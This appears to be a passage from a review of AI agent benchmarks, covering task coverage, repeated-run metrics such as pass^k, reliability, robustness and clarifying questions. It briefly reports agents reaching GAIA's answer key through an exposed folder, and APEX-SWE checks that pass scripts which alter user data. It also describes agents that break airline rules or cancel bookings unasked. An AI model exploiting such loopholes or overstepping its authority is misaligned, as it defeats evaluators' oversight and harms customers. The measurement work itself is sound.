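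Broad tests can also give very different estimates of how capable agents are. In October 2025 the best model on GDPval matched or beat professionals in nearly half of comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index did so on one project in forty. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes this partly to GDPval's instructions being more detailed than those freelancers receive. That may be part of the reason, but Mazeika and colleagues checked that each Remote Labor Index brief and its files contained enough information to complete the project. The kind of work probably matters at least as much. GDPval has many written documents and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index has a large share of animation, audio, architecture and 3D design.

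Task length is a less convincing explanation, although the freelance projects took people longer. Within the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers more time. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. For software tasks, by contrast, METR found that agents succeed less often as length increases. Adding longer tasks of the same kind therefore can't make up for missing kinds of work.

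### Why software dominates

Wang and colleagues suggest that test-makers favour work that is easy to describe in writing and to check. The broad tests offer some support for this, because even they leave out work that is hard to grade. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing with clients, as well as search-engine optimisation, whose results take months to appear. Agents' Last Exam rejects "design a role-playing game with monsters" as a task. It accepts reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original, but this tests copying instead of design.

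Other possible reasons are that AI developers understand software better than most kinds of work, and that they use and sell coding agents themselves. The mapping shows where the tasks are concentrated, but not how much each reason contributes, if at all.

Language-model graders may make more kinds of work testable. APEX-Agents, which tests professional tasks that span several applications, uses one to check a list of requirements, according to the survey *Work Agents* (2026). *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) used one to grade answers to 615 questions from business-school cases. In one case, the model has to advise a hospital on whether to promote an excellent doctor who does not fit its collaborative culture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the grading criteria on average but met every criterion on only 49.6% of questions. The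 model only wrote answers and did no agent work. A real manager would also have to find out what the doctor's colleagues think and deal with the consequences of the decision.

But a language-model grader can score agents much too high. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one until it gave older agents about the same automation rate as human evaluators did, roughly 3%. The same grader then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the agents mostly correctly. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, which is the kind of work that agents do badly.

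### Whether software skill makes up for the gaps

The tests' concentration on software would matter less if programming skill carried over to other work. Wang and colleagues concede that it might, since people use software in almost every field. Agents already do some other work by programming. A third of the public tasks on Agents' Last Exam are meant for graphical software, but agents often write scripts instead. Zhu also found that an average of other tests predicts most of the variation in scores on work-like tests, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen rapidly. Both results fit this view, but neither is strong evidence that programming skill is the cause, because developers have also trained models on other kinds of work.

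Results from Sun and colleagues suggest a limit to how far software skill carries over. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks but completed only 24.0% of Agents' Last Exam. It did no better on the exam tasks that command-line agents could attempt, completing 23.3% of them, so trouble with graphical software doesn't explain the gap. The exam's tasks are also harder than Terminal-Bench's, so the lower score alone doesn't prove that software skill fails to carry over.

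Sun and colleagues classified the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and attributed about three-quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, rather than to poor execution. They concluded that the agent mainly lacked knowledge of the field and improvised scripts where a professional would have used specialised software. The analysis covers only one agent, and newer ones score much higher, but it suggests that programming skill helps an agent carry out a plan but not choose one that an engineer or film editor would consider sound.

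Programming skill probably carries over best to work that consists of transforming files, such as cleaning data or filling in a financial model. There is less reason to expect it to help with supervising people, negotiating or getting information out of a reluctant colleague. It is a reasonable hypothesis that programming skill carries over to these activities too, but they have the fewest tests, so nobody can yet measure how far it does.

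### Sampling work better

Wang and colleagues recommend that new tests either target neglected digital fields, such as law and management, or aim for wide coverage. They also recommend more tasks that involve other people, and tasks written by people who do the work. They found that generated tasks tend to capture simplified fragments of a job.

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) explains that job titles alone are a poor basis for choosing tasks, because an occupation contains many kinds of activity and the same action can serve different purposes. For example, compiling a table from several reports might be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, and the two have different standards. Hua and colleagues therefore grouped O\*NET's task statements into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis and record-keeping. A test-maker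 could use these groups to draw tasks from each activity in a grant manager's job, and to notice if a test covered only analysis.

They also ask test-makers to report the conditions of the work. An agent that receives a prepared file of evidence has an easier job than one that has to search an archive, because somebody has already decided what is relevant. Drafting a decision for a manager also differs from making it. Two test-makers could both claim to cover grant management yet give agents quite different responsibilities.

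Finally, Hua and colleagues distinguish what the work has to produce from what the grader checks. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software test, the agent has to write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six checks confirm that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded list with the original. The researchers wrote three scripts that altered the data, and all three passed. One extra check caught them. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, an agent could alter the source data and still pass.

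If a task's instructions or the test's own claims include a requirement that the test doesn't check, Hua and colleagues say that the test-maker should add a check or make a narrower claim. If the requirement comes only from the wider job, the score is still valid for what the test claims to measure. In their GDPval example about managing grants, the final sign-off and archiving come after the task ends, so a GDPval score can support a claim about preparing the document, but not about running the whole process.

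A random sample of real jobs would also show how much work a test leaves out, if the test-maker reports the jobs it dropped. Suppose a company draws 100 jobs from its records and drops 40 because it cannot grade them or because they require talking to clients. An agent completes 30 of the remaining 60. The published success rate would be 50%, but the agent's rate on the original 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how it would do on the 40 dropped jobs. Mazeika and colleagues report some of the figures needed for this calculation. They judged 43 of Upwork's 64 categories of work suitable for testing, and their final set covers 23. Calculating the range for freelance work as a whole would also require the number of jobs in the other 41 categories.

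## Whether an agent succeeds repeatedly and under changed conditions

A published success rate usually comes from one attempt at each task or the average of a few attempts under the same conditions. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten airline tasks several times. Agent A solves eight on every attempt and never solves the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Both average 80%, so a leaderboard of success rates would rank them equally.

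Repeated attempts reveal the difference. For a single task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Another measure, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)². It equals 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for a task that it solves half the time.

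| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Which agent is more useful depends on what happens after a failed attempt. A programmer who can test five attempts at a repair and keep one that works would prefer agent B, which almost never fails five times in a row. An airline would prefer agent A, because every attempt affects a customer and staff can take over the kinds of request that agent A always fails.

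Real agents fall between these extremes. If an agent's average success rate is p, its pass^k is at least p^k, as with agent B, and at most p, as with agent A. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for agents, reports that one of its models solved 81.6% of the retail tasks in τ²-bench on a single attempt but had a pass^4 of 56.1%. Its pass^4 would have been about 44% if the model had been equally likely to solve every task. The model was therefore closer to agent B than to agent A, although it must have solved some tasks much more reliably than others.

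### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

A tester does not know p and has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. *WRIT* (2026), another paper on training agents, gives the usual formula. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds in three attempts out of four, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.56, which is too high on average. The estimate of pass^4 is 0, because one of the four attempts failed.

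The gap between the two measures can be large even for coding agents, which don't interact with a simulated customer. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of software work beyond fixing reported bugs, pass^3 scores were one-third to one-half of pass@3 scores. The paper also suggests comparing pass^3 with the average success rate, because close values mean the agent mostly solves the same tasks each time.

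Repeated runs can also help distinguish between agents with equal success rates. On Senior SWE-Bench, another coding test, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7% on pass@1, according to Ehrenberg (2026), so a buyer could not choose between them by average success rate. In July 2026, the benchmark began to give each model three attempts and to report both pass@3 and pass^3.

### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

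Repeating an identical task measures consistency, but an agent also has to cope with changing conditions. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics for their four aspects of reliability. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory, by distribution | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
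| | Trajectory, by sequence | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when somebody rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
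| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

**Consistency.** Outcome consistency uses the formula above, with the observed success rate in place of p. After five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Because a few runs often agree by chance, agent B would average about 0.49 over five runs, above its true 0.36. The preprint used a different formula, which gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, so its consistency scores can't be compared with the current ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' public dashboard, explains the correction.

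The resource metric is e^(−CV), where CV is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), averaged over resources such as cost and time. If the standard deviation is half the mean for each resource, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. A company that pays a fixed price might accept this much variation, but one that pays per token would have trouble setting a budget.

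**Robustness.** All three robustness metrics divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under the original conditions, with a maximum of 1. For rewording,

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / original accuracy, 1).

The robustness score is an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its original success rate. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, as does one that drops from 40% to 30%, so the score doesn't depend on how capable the agent was originally.

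**Predictability.** After finishing a task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. The metric based on the Brier score is

1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the confidence on a scale of 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose an agent solves 80% of its tasks and always states 80% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence cannot help an airline decide which bookings to check. The agent still gets 0.84 on this metric. Discrimination measures what this agent lacks. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success.

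**Safety.** A language model reads each trajectory and looks for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or failing to verify a customer's identity. It also grades the severity of what went wrong, and the researchers give weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to low, medium and high severity. The combined score is

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because a rare disaster would hardly affect an average, and they treat any fall in safety as a separate constraint. The safety score has a similar weakness. An agent that breaks a serious rule in 1% of tasks and one that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks both score 0.99, so a buyer would need to see the violations to tell the two agents apart.

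*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing agents in finance with measures of this kind, without combining them. It recommends setting a minimum acceptable result for each measure before the runs begin, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another.

### Fifteen models on two tests

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The general-capability test was GAIA, with 165 questions, and the domain-specific test was τ-bench's airline domain, limited to the 26 tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. They set the models to their least random output where the provider allowed it. They warn that this may overstate how reliable the same agents are in normal use, since the most accurate setting may involve more randomness.

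Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to the dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The gap between the tests may be because τ-bench offers a fixed set of tools in a closed simulation, while an agent on GAIA may visit almost any part of the web. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the tests may also contribute.

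Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that accuracy and reliability are only weakly related. Accuracy ranges from 12.9% to 79.2% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.85. The most and least accurate agents have the same outcome consistency, 0.84. The least accurate agent is consistent mainly because it keeps failing the same questions, so a consistency score is of little use to a buyer without the success rate.

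Faults in a scaffold can also make an agent look consistent. While preparing the final version of the study, the researchers found that their GAIA scaffold lacked a component for opening spreadsheets, so agents failed every question that included a spreadsheet, and these repeated failures counted as perfect consistency. The researchers fixed the fault and closed three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including a folder that held the answer key.

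More capable models were not always more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Models that reason before acting were generally more reliable than other models, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

From run to run, agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for using the same mix of actions and 0.53 for using them in the same sequence. Order often makes no difference when an agent is looking up facts, but it matters in a task like Ana's rebooking.

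The agents also became better at estimating how often they succeed, but not always at recognising which attempts had failed. For most models on τ-bench, keeping only the attempts with the highest stated confidence was no better than keeping a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and a Brier-based score of 0.844 for that model. An agent with the same accuracy that always stated 79.5% confidence would have scored 0.837, so the model's confidence added very little information.

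Errors in the answer key distort predictability most. If the key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and says so is marked wrong and looks overconfident. Almost every agent had better predictability and safety on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the full set of 50, while consistency and robustness showed no reliable change.

### Tool faults and reworded instructions

On GAIA, tool failures did little harm to most agents. Fourteen of the 15 scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults, and the other scored 0.62. Changes to the format of data and tools also had small effects, with a lowest score of 0.91. Rewording the instructions did more harm. Prompt robustness scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, and the median of 0.82 means that the typical agent lost 18% of its original accuracy.

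GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways to imitate how people type, with abbreviations, missing capitals, small typing errors and sentence fragments. It was told to preserve all the information. For example, a question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became a hurried message ending in "pls". On τ-bench, the simulated customer used the same style for the rest of the conversation. If GPT-4o accidentally dropped a detail the agent needed, the task could no longer be solved, so some of the drop in scores may come from missing information.

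Rewording lowered accuracy less on τ-bench. The dashboard's averages over the two tests imply that the 15 agents kept about 90% of their accuracy there, compared with 82% on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools limit the effect of a misreading, because only a few sequences of calls make sense. On the open web, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search and get further from the answer with each step.

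The researchers find it surprising that agents cope with technical failures but struggle with reworded instructions. This may be partly because the two disturbances were not equally strong. The fault-injection software selected 20% of tool calls and, according to the published pseudocode, retried each one up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries would fail about 10.5% of the time, so the agent would receive an error on only about 2% of its calls. In a run with 20 calls, the chance of receiving any error would be about one in three, whereas the reworded instructions affected every task.

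*Claw-Eval* (2026) tested three models while each call to a simulated service had a 0, 20%, 40% or 60% chance of failing, independently of the other calls. A failed call either returned an error message or was delayed by two to four seconds. The agents could usually complete a task at least once in three attempts, and this measure (pass@3) hardly changed as the failure rate rose from 0 to 60%. But the share of tasks they completed all three times (pass^3) fell sharply.

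Claude Opus 4.6 held up best in that experiment, with a pass^3 of 56.5% at the highest failure rate, although the gap between its pass@3 and pass^3 grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro started ahead of GLM-5-Turbo but lost almost twice as much, so scoring higher with working tools did not mean coping better with broken ones. The two studies' results are compatible if agents can handle occasional errors but not frequent ones. The harsher test is more relevant to a company whose internal systems often time out.

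The changes to data formats were also fairly mild. On τ-bench, for instance, the software renamed `flight_number` to `flightNumber` and changed 14:00 to 2:00 PM. An airline that moves to a new reservation system might change what its records contain and which steps a booking requires. Rabanser and colleagues say their tests do not yet include disruptions such as database migrations and new versions of an interface.

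### One model, two reliability profiles

The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that reliability measured on a general-capability test often does not carry over to particular domains, which limits how much work such a test can save a buyer.

| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Resource consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
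| Robustness to changed formats | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Rank among 15 agents | 8th | 2nd |

An airline that had only the GAIA results would underestimate both how consistently GPT-5.5 handles bookings and how often it breaks a rule. GPT-5.5 violated at least one constraint in about 1% of GAIA tasks and 6% of airline tasks. The airline violations had an average severity of 0.6 on the scale where 1 is high. Because most tasks had no violation, the model still received a safety score of 0.96.

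The difference in compliance extends beyond GPT-5.5. The dashboard's averages imply that the 15 agents broke at least one constraint in about 16% of the airline tasks and 0.3% of the GAIA tasks. Agents answering GAIA questions have few opportunities to break a rule because they do not handle money or bookings. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. A nearly perfect safety score on GAIA is therefore almost no evidence of how safely an agent would issue refunds.

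GPT-4o judged the trajectories behind these figures, using a different list of rules for each test. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges have reliability problems. The gap between 16% and 0.3% is probably too large for ordinary judging errors to explain, but the exact rates are less reliable.

The study has only one test of each kind, which limits what it can show about general-capability and domain-specific tests as groups. GAIA and τ-bench differ in breadth, but also in whether the agent uses the open web and whether it talks to a customer. The researchers also used a different scaffold for each test, so the two GPT-5.5 columns come from different agents. The gap in reliability could come from any of these differences. Legal research on the web is domain-specific work, but it might produce a profile more like GAIA's. AppWorld might produce one more like τ-bench's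 because its apps are simulated, even though it is a broader test.

Separating these explanations would require running the same agent on several tests of each kind, some open and some closed. Even without those tests, an employer cannot assume that a reliability figure from either existing test will hold for a third kind of work, because reliability can differ this much between two tests. The employer needs repeated runs on tasks from the job itself.

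### When repeated attempts change the ranking

The best agent on a single attempt is not always the best over several. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) describes Sierra's τ-bench leaderboard as of May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall pass^1, at 0.70, but Qwen3.5 had the highest pass^4, at 0.56. Qwen3.5 was only third on pass^1, but its score fell 12 points between one attempt and four, while its rivals' scores fell about 18. Newer models have since overtaken both, which makes the example less useful for choosing a model now.

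Chance may also partly explain the change in order. Qwen3.5's pass^1 must have been about 0.68, two points below Claude Opus 4.5's. If Claude's score fell by the typical 18 points, it ended about four points behind Qwen3.5 at pass^4. On 300 tasks, a pass^4 near 0.55 has a standard error of almost three points, so another set of runs could easily restore the original order.

A test of assistants for cars provides another example. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard* lists these baseline results from its organisers:

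| Model | Average pass@1 | Average pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

GPT-5.2 leads by a point on a single attempt but comes third when all three attempts must succeed (pass^3). Claude Opus 4.6 is the most consistent overall, but its pass^3 is 0.80 on the basic tasks and only 0.46 on those with ambiguous requests. Its overall lead would therefore be of little use to a carmaker whose drivers often give vague instructions.

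An agent's pass^4 can rise more than its pass^1 simply because it succeeds more often on single attempts, without any separate improvement in consistency. Mazaheri and Mazaheri compare GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning on τ-bench. Reasoning raised its pass^1 by 14 points and its pass^4 by 23, and they conclude that it improved consistency more than single-attempt success. But if an agent solves every task with the same probability, raising that probability from 0.66 to 0.80 raises pass^4 from 0.19 to 0.41, a gain of 22 points. The increase in single-attempt success could therefore account for nearly all of the 23-point gain.

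A tester could separate the two effects by looking at the results for each task. If reasoning raised many tasks from two or three successes in four attempts to four, the agent became more consistent at work it could already do. If the gains came mostly from tasks it had always failed, the agent became more capable. Sierra makes such checks possible by marking leaderboard entries as verified when they include the full trajectories.

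The choice of k also affects how agents rank. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks that an agent never fails, so a larger k favours an agent that reliably solves some tasks over one that sometimes solves almost any task. When a benchmark publishes scores for each value of k, as τ-bench does from 1 to 4, a buyer can see whether the choice of k changes which agent scores best.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

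Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately, even though a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable. An agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent, and if it states complete confidence each time, it is also perfectly calibrated. But current models are far from that point on realistic tests, they say, and two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ as much as agents A and B do. The researchers also expect test-makers to keep producing harder tests as models improve, so accuracy on the newest ones should stay below 100%.

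The objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises, because a more accurate agent has less room to be inconsistent. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)² and its pass^5 is at least a⁵.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.95 |

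On some tests, agents now score high enough to fall in the last row. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, so measuring its outcome consistency there would add almost no information. On Agents' Last Exam, where the best agent completes 45.9% of the public tasks, outcome consistency could still have almost any value. The reply from Rabanser and colleagues therefore still holds for hard tests, but no longer for every realistic test.

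Even at 99%, the importance of the remaining failures depends on whether someone reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can reject a bad one, so an agent that fails unpredictably in 10% of cases may still be a useful assistant. The same agent would be unacceptable if it changed a company's database without review.

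They also consider whether consistency is always desirable. Someone using an agent to generate ideas would not want the same list every time, and an agent that tries several routes may get past an obstacle that stops one with a fixed plan. They suggest that users leave out or reweight the metrics that do not suit their purpose. This is sensible, but a company that chooses the weights after seeing the results could make almost any agent look reliable.

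It is still uncertain whether agents that score well on these metrics fail less often in actual use. Rabanser and colleagues match three publicised failures to metrics that might have given a warning, but they did so only after the failures had happened. For instance, they connect the illegal advice that New York City's chatbot gave businesses to calibration and outcome consistency. Better evidence would come from measuring agents before deployment and checking whether those with higher scores later caused fewer incidents.

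The argument from capability is weakest for robustness. High accuracy under one set of conditions limits how inconsistent an agent can be under those conditions, but not how far its accuracy can fall when the wording, tools or data change. An agent could still score 99% on the clear specifications of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro and do much worse on the hurried requests that a company's staff write.

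## Decisions, side effects and costs that success rates leave out

An agent can pass a task on every attempt and still handle it badly. Suppose Ana wants to fly to Berlin on Thursday and hasn't said whether she wants the morning or the evening flight. The agent books the morning flight without asking. In the test-maker's script she happens to prefer the morning, so the database matches the expected copy and the attempt scores 1. An agent that asked her first would get the same score. With real passengers, the agent that guesses would book some of them on the wrong flight.

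### Six decisions

The agent acted when it should have asked. AgentAtlas (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, May 2026) names six decisions that an agent must get right during a task.

| Decision | When it is right | An error in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The request is clear, authorised and safe | Cancelling a booking she only asked about |
| Ask | Without more information, the agent would probably do something wrong or unsafe | Guessing which Thursday flight she wants |
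| Refuse | The action is forbidden, harmful or beyond the agent's authority | Changing her basic-economy ticket because she insists |
| Stop | The task is finished or impossible, or more action would be pointless or unsafe | Searching for more flights after she has her new seat |
| Confirm | The action is allowed but sensitive or irreversible | Cancelling her Tuesday seat before she agrees |
| Recover | Something has gone wrong and needs repair or a new plan | Ignoring an error from the booking tool and telling her she has a seat |

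A check of the final database would catch the forbidden change and the missing seat. It would catch the guess only if the guess was wrong, and it would miss the early cancellation if Ana later agreed to it. It would also miss the opposite faults, such as asking her to confirm every search.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri also separate the kind of mistake from its consequence, because the same mistake can be harmless or serious. If the agent opens another passenger's reservation and corrects the mistake at once, it has only wasted a step. If it reads the details out to Ana, it has leaked private information, and if it cancels the reservation, that passenger loses a seat. Only the cancellation changes the database, so an agent could leak the information and still pass.

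Models are fairly good at naming the right decision when someone describes the situation to them. Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave eight models 684 short descriptions and a list of the six options, and seven of the models chose the expected answer 86–95% of the time. However, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the descriptions and the expected answers, and no person checked a sample, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model. The models also only had to pick an answer, while an agent in the middle of a booking has to notice for itself that it has a decision to make.

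### What 15 agent tests measure

Mazaheri and Mazaheri audited 15 agent tests on six aspects of behaviour. For each aspect, they gave a test 2 points if it scores that aspect directly, 1 if its tasks involve the aspect without isolating it, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how many tests received each score.

| Aspect | Strong (2) | Partial (1) | Absent (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | 9 | 6 | 0 |
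| Security | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Diagnosis of what went wrong in a run | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| The six decisions | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Memory and state | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 6 | 9 |

These scores are the two researchers' own judgements, and some are open to dispute. For example, they gave τ-bench 2 points for the six decisions, although its grader compares databases and does not label any decision as right or wrong.

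The counts also depend on which tests are included. The paper's text lists a slightly different set of 15 from the table behind these figures. The text's set includes a study made specifically to measure efficiency, which would presumably have earned 2 points. A cautious reading of the zero for efficiency is that the tests people usually quote leave it out and separate studies measure it.

### Asking before acting

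A request to "organize" a list can mean several things. In an example from *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a test of how coding agents handle vague instructions, GPT-5 Coder asked whether the user meant sorting, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to get to the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and wrote code to sort the list by ID in ascending order, and such code can run without an error and still do the wrong thing.

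The best-known estimate of how much asking questions helps an agent comes from Edwards and Schuster's *Ask or Assume?* (March 2026). They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands scaffold on a version of SWE-bench Verified whose instructions lack important details. The first and last figures in the table come from *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about this research.

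| Instructions and set-up | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete, with no chance to ask | 54.8% |
| Incomplete, with one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Incomplete, with a separate agent looking for missing information | 69.4% |
| Complete | 70.4% |

Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite the rise from 61.2% to 69.4% as the benefit of asking selectively, but both agents in that comparison could ask questions. The 8.2-point gain came from a scaffold that separates spotting gaps in the instructions from writing code, and some of it may have nothing to do with questions. Being able to ask at all added another 6.4 points. Together, the two gains recovered almost everything the agent had lost through the incomplete instructions.

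These figures may understate the value of asking, because a model that remembers a SWE-bench issue from training can fill in a missing detail without a question. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) reports that the largest gain from interaction on underspecified software tasks was 74% over working without it.

A company can't tell how much an agent's questions help by comparing runs with questions to runs without them in its own logs. In every set-up that Edwards and Schuster tried, the agent resolved fewer of the tasks on which it asked questions than of those on which it didn't. Mazaheri and Mazaheri explain that the agent tended to ask about the harder and more ambiguous tasks. A fair comparison is between agents on the same tasks, as in the table.

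More questions are not always better, so a test of asking has to penalise both silence and pestering. *HiL Bench* consists of software and database tasks with "blockers", such as missing or contradictory information, that the agent discovers only as it works. Its main score is

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the agent's questions that address a blocker and R is the share of blockers that it asks about. Suppose a task has four blockers. An agent that asks one question, about one of them, scores 0.40. An agent that asks 20 questions and covers all four scores 0.33, and one that asks five questions and covers all four scores 0.89. When models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, none recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information.

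Newer agents are still weak at asking questions. *CONTRA* (October 2026) reports that methods which leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. Its own method first collects many possible questions and then discards the unnecessary ones. With models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this method chose questions better than three others with the same five-question limit. It also did better than Claude Code and OpenHands running the same model. The method's designers made the comparison, but it suggests that how well an agent asks questions depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

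Researchers can adapt existing tests to measure this. Scale Labs made 285 underspecified variants of tasks from three agent tests, including SWE-Bench Pro, and ran them with each test's original software. The difference between an agent's scores on the complete and underspecified versions shows how much it depends on clear instructions, which an ordinary leaderboard score does not measure.

### Steps, time and money

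An agent can also reach the right result by a long and expensive route. The study of efficiency that Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite is from June 2025. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, had two computer-science students work out the fewest steps a person would need for each OSWorld task. They then reduced each agent's credit for taking more:

weighted score = average of r × (human steps / agent steps),

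where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If a person needs six steps and the agent succeeds in 15, the task counts for 0.4 instead of 1.

They counted the human steps in two ways. The first counts every action as a step. The second, stricter count groups into one step all the actions a person could take from a single view of the screen, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. The two most successful agents scored as follows.

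| Agent | Success rate | Weighted, single actions | Weighted, grouped actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 23.7% | 14.3% |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 41.4% | 28.2% | 17.4% |

Abhyankar and colleagues write that the best agent scored 42.5%, but only 17.4% on the strictest measure, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri repeat both figures. The table shows that the figures belong to different agents. UI-TARS-1.5 fell from 42.5% to 14.3%, and Agent S2 fell from 41.4% to 17.4%. Attributing both figures to one agent hides a change in ranking. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded slightly more often, but Agent S2 wasted fewer steps and led on both weighted scores.

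Unnecessary actions explain only part of the drop. On spreadsheet tasks, the human route averages 13.6 single actions, or 5.9 groups of actions. An agent that copied the person exactly, but looked at the screen after each action, would keep only about 43% of its credit on the stricter, grouped score. The single-action score therefore better measures wasted effort, while the grouped score indicates how much faster an agent could be if it planned several actions at once.

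The absolute figures are out of date. In 2025 an agent could take 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a task that takes a person less than 30 seconds. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed newer agents on 50 representative OSWorld tasks in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort scored 90.8%, counting partial credit, and took about 90 seconds per task.

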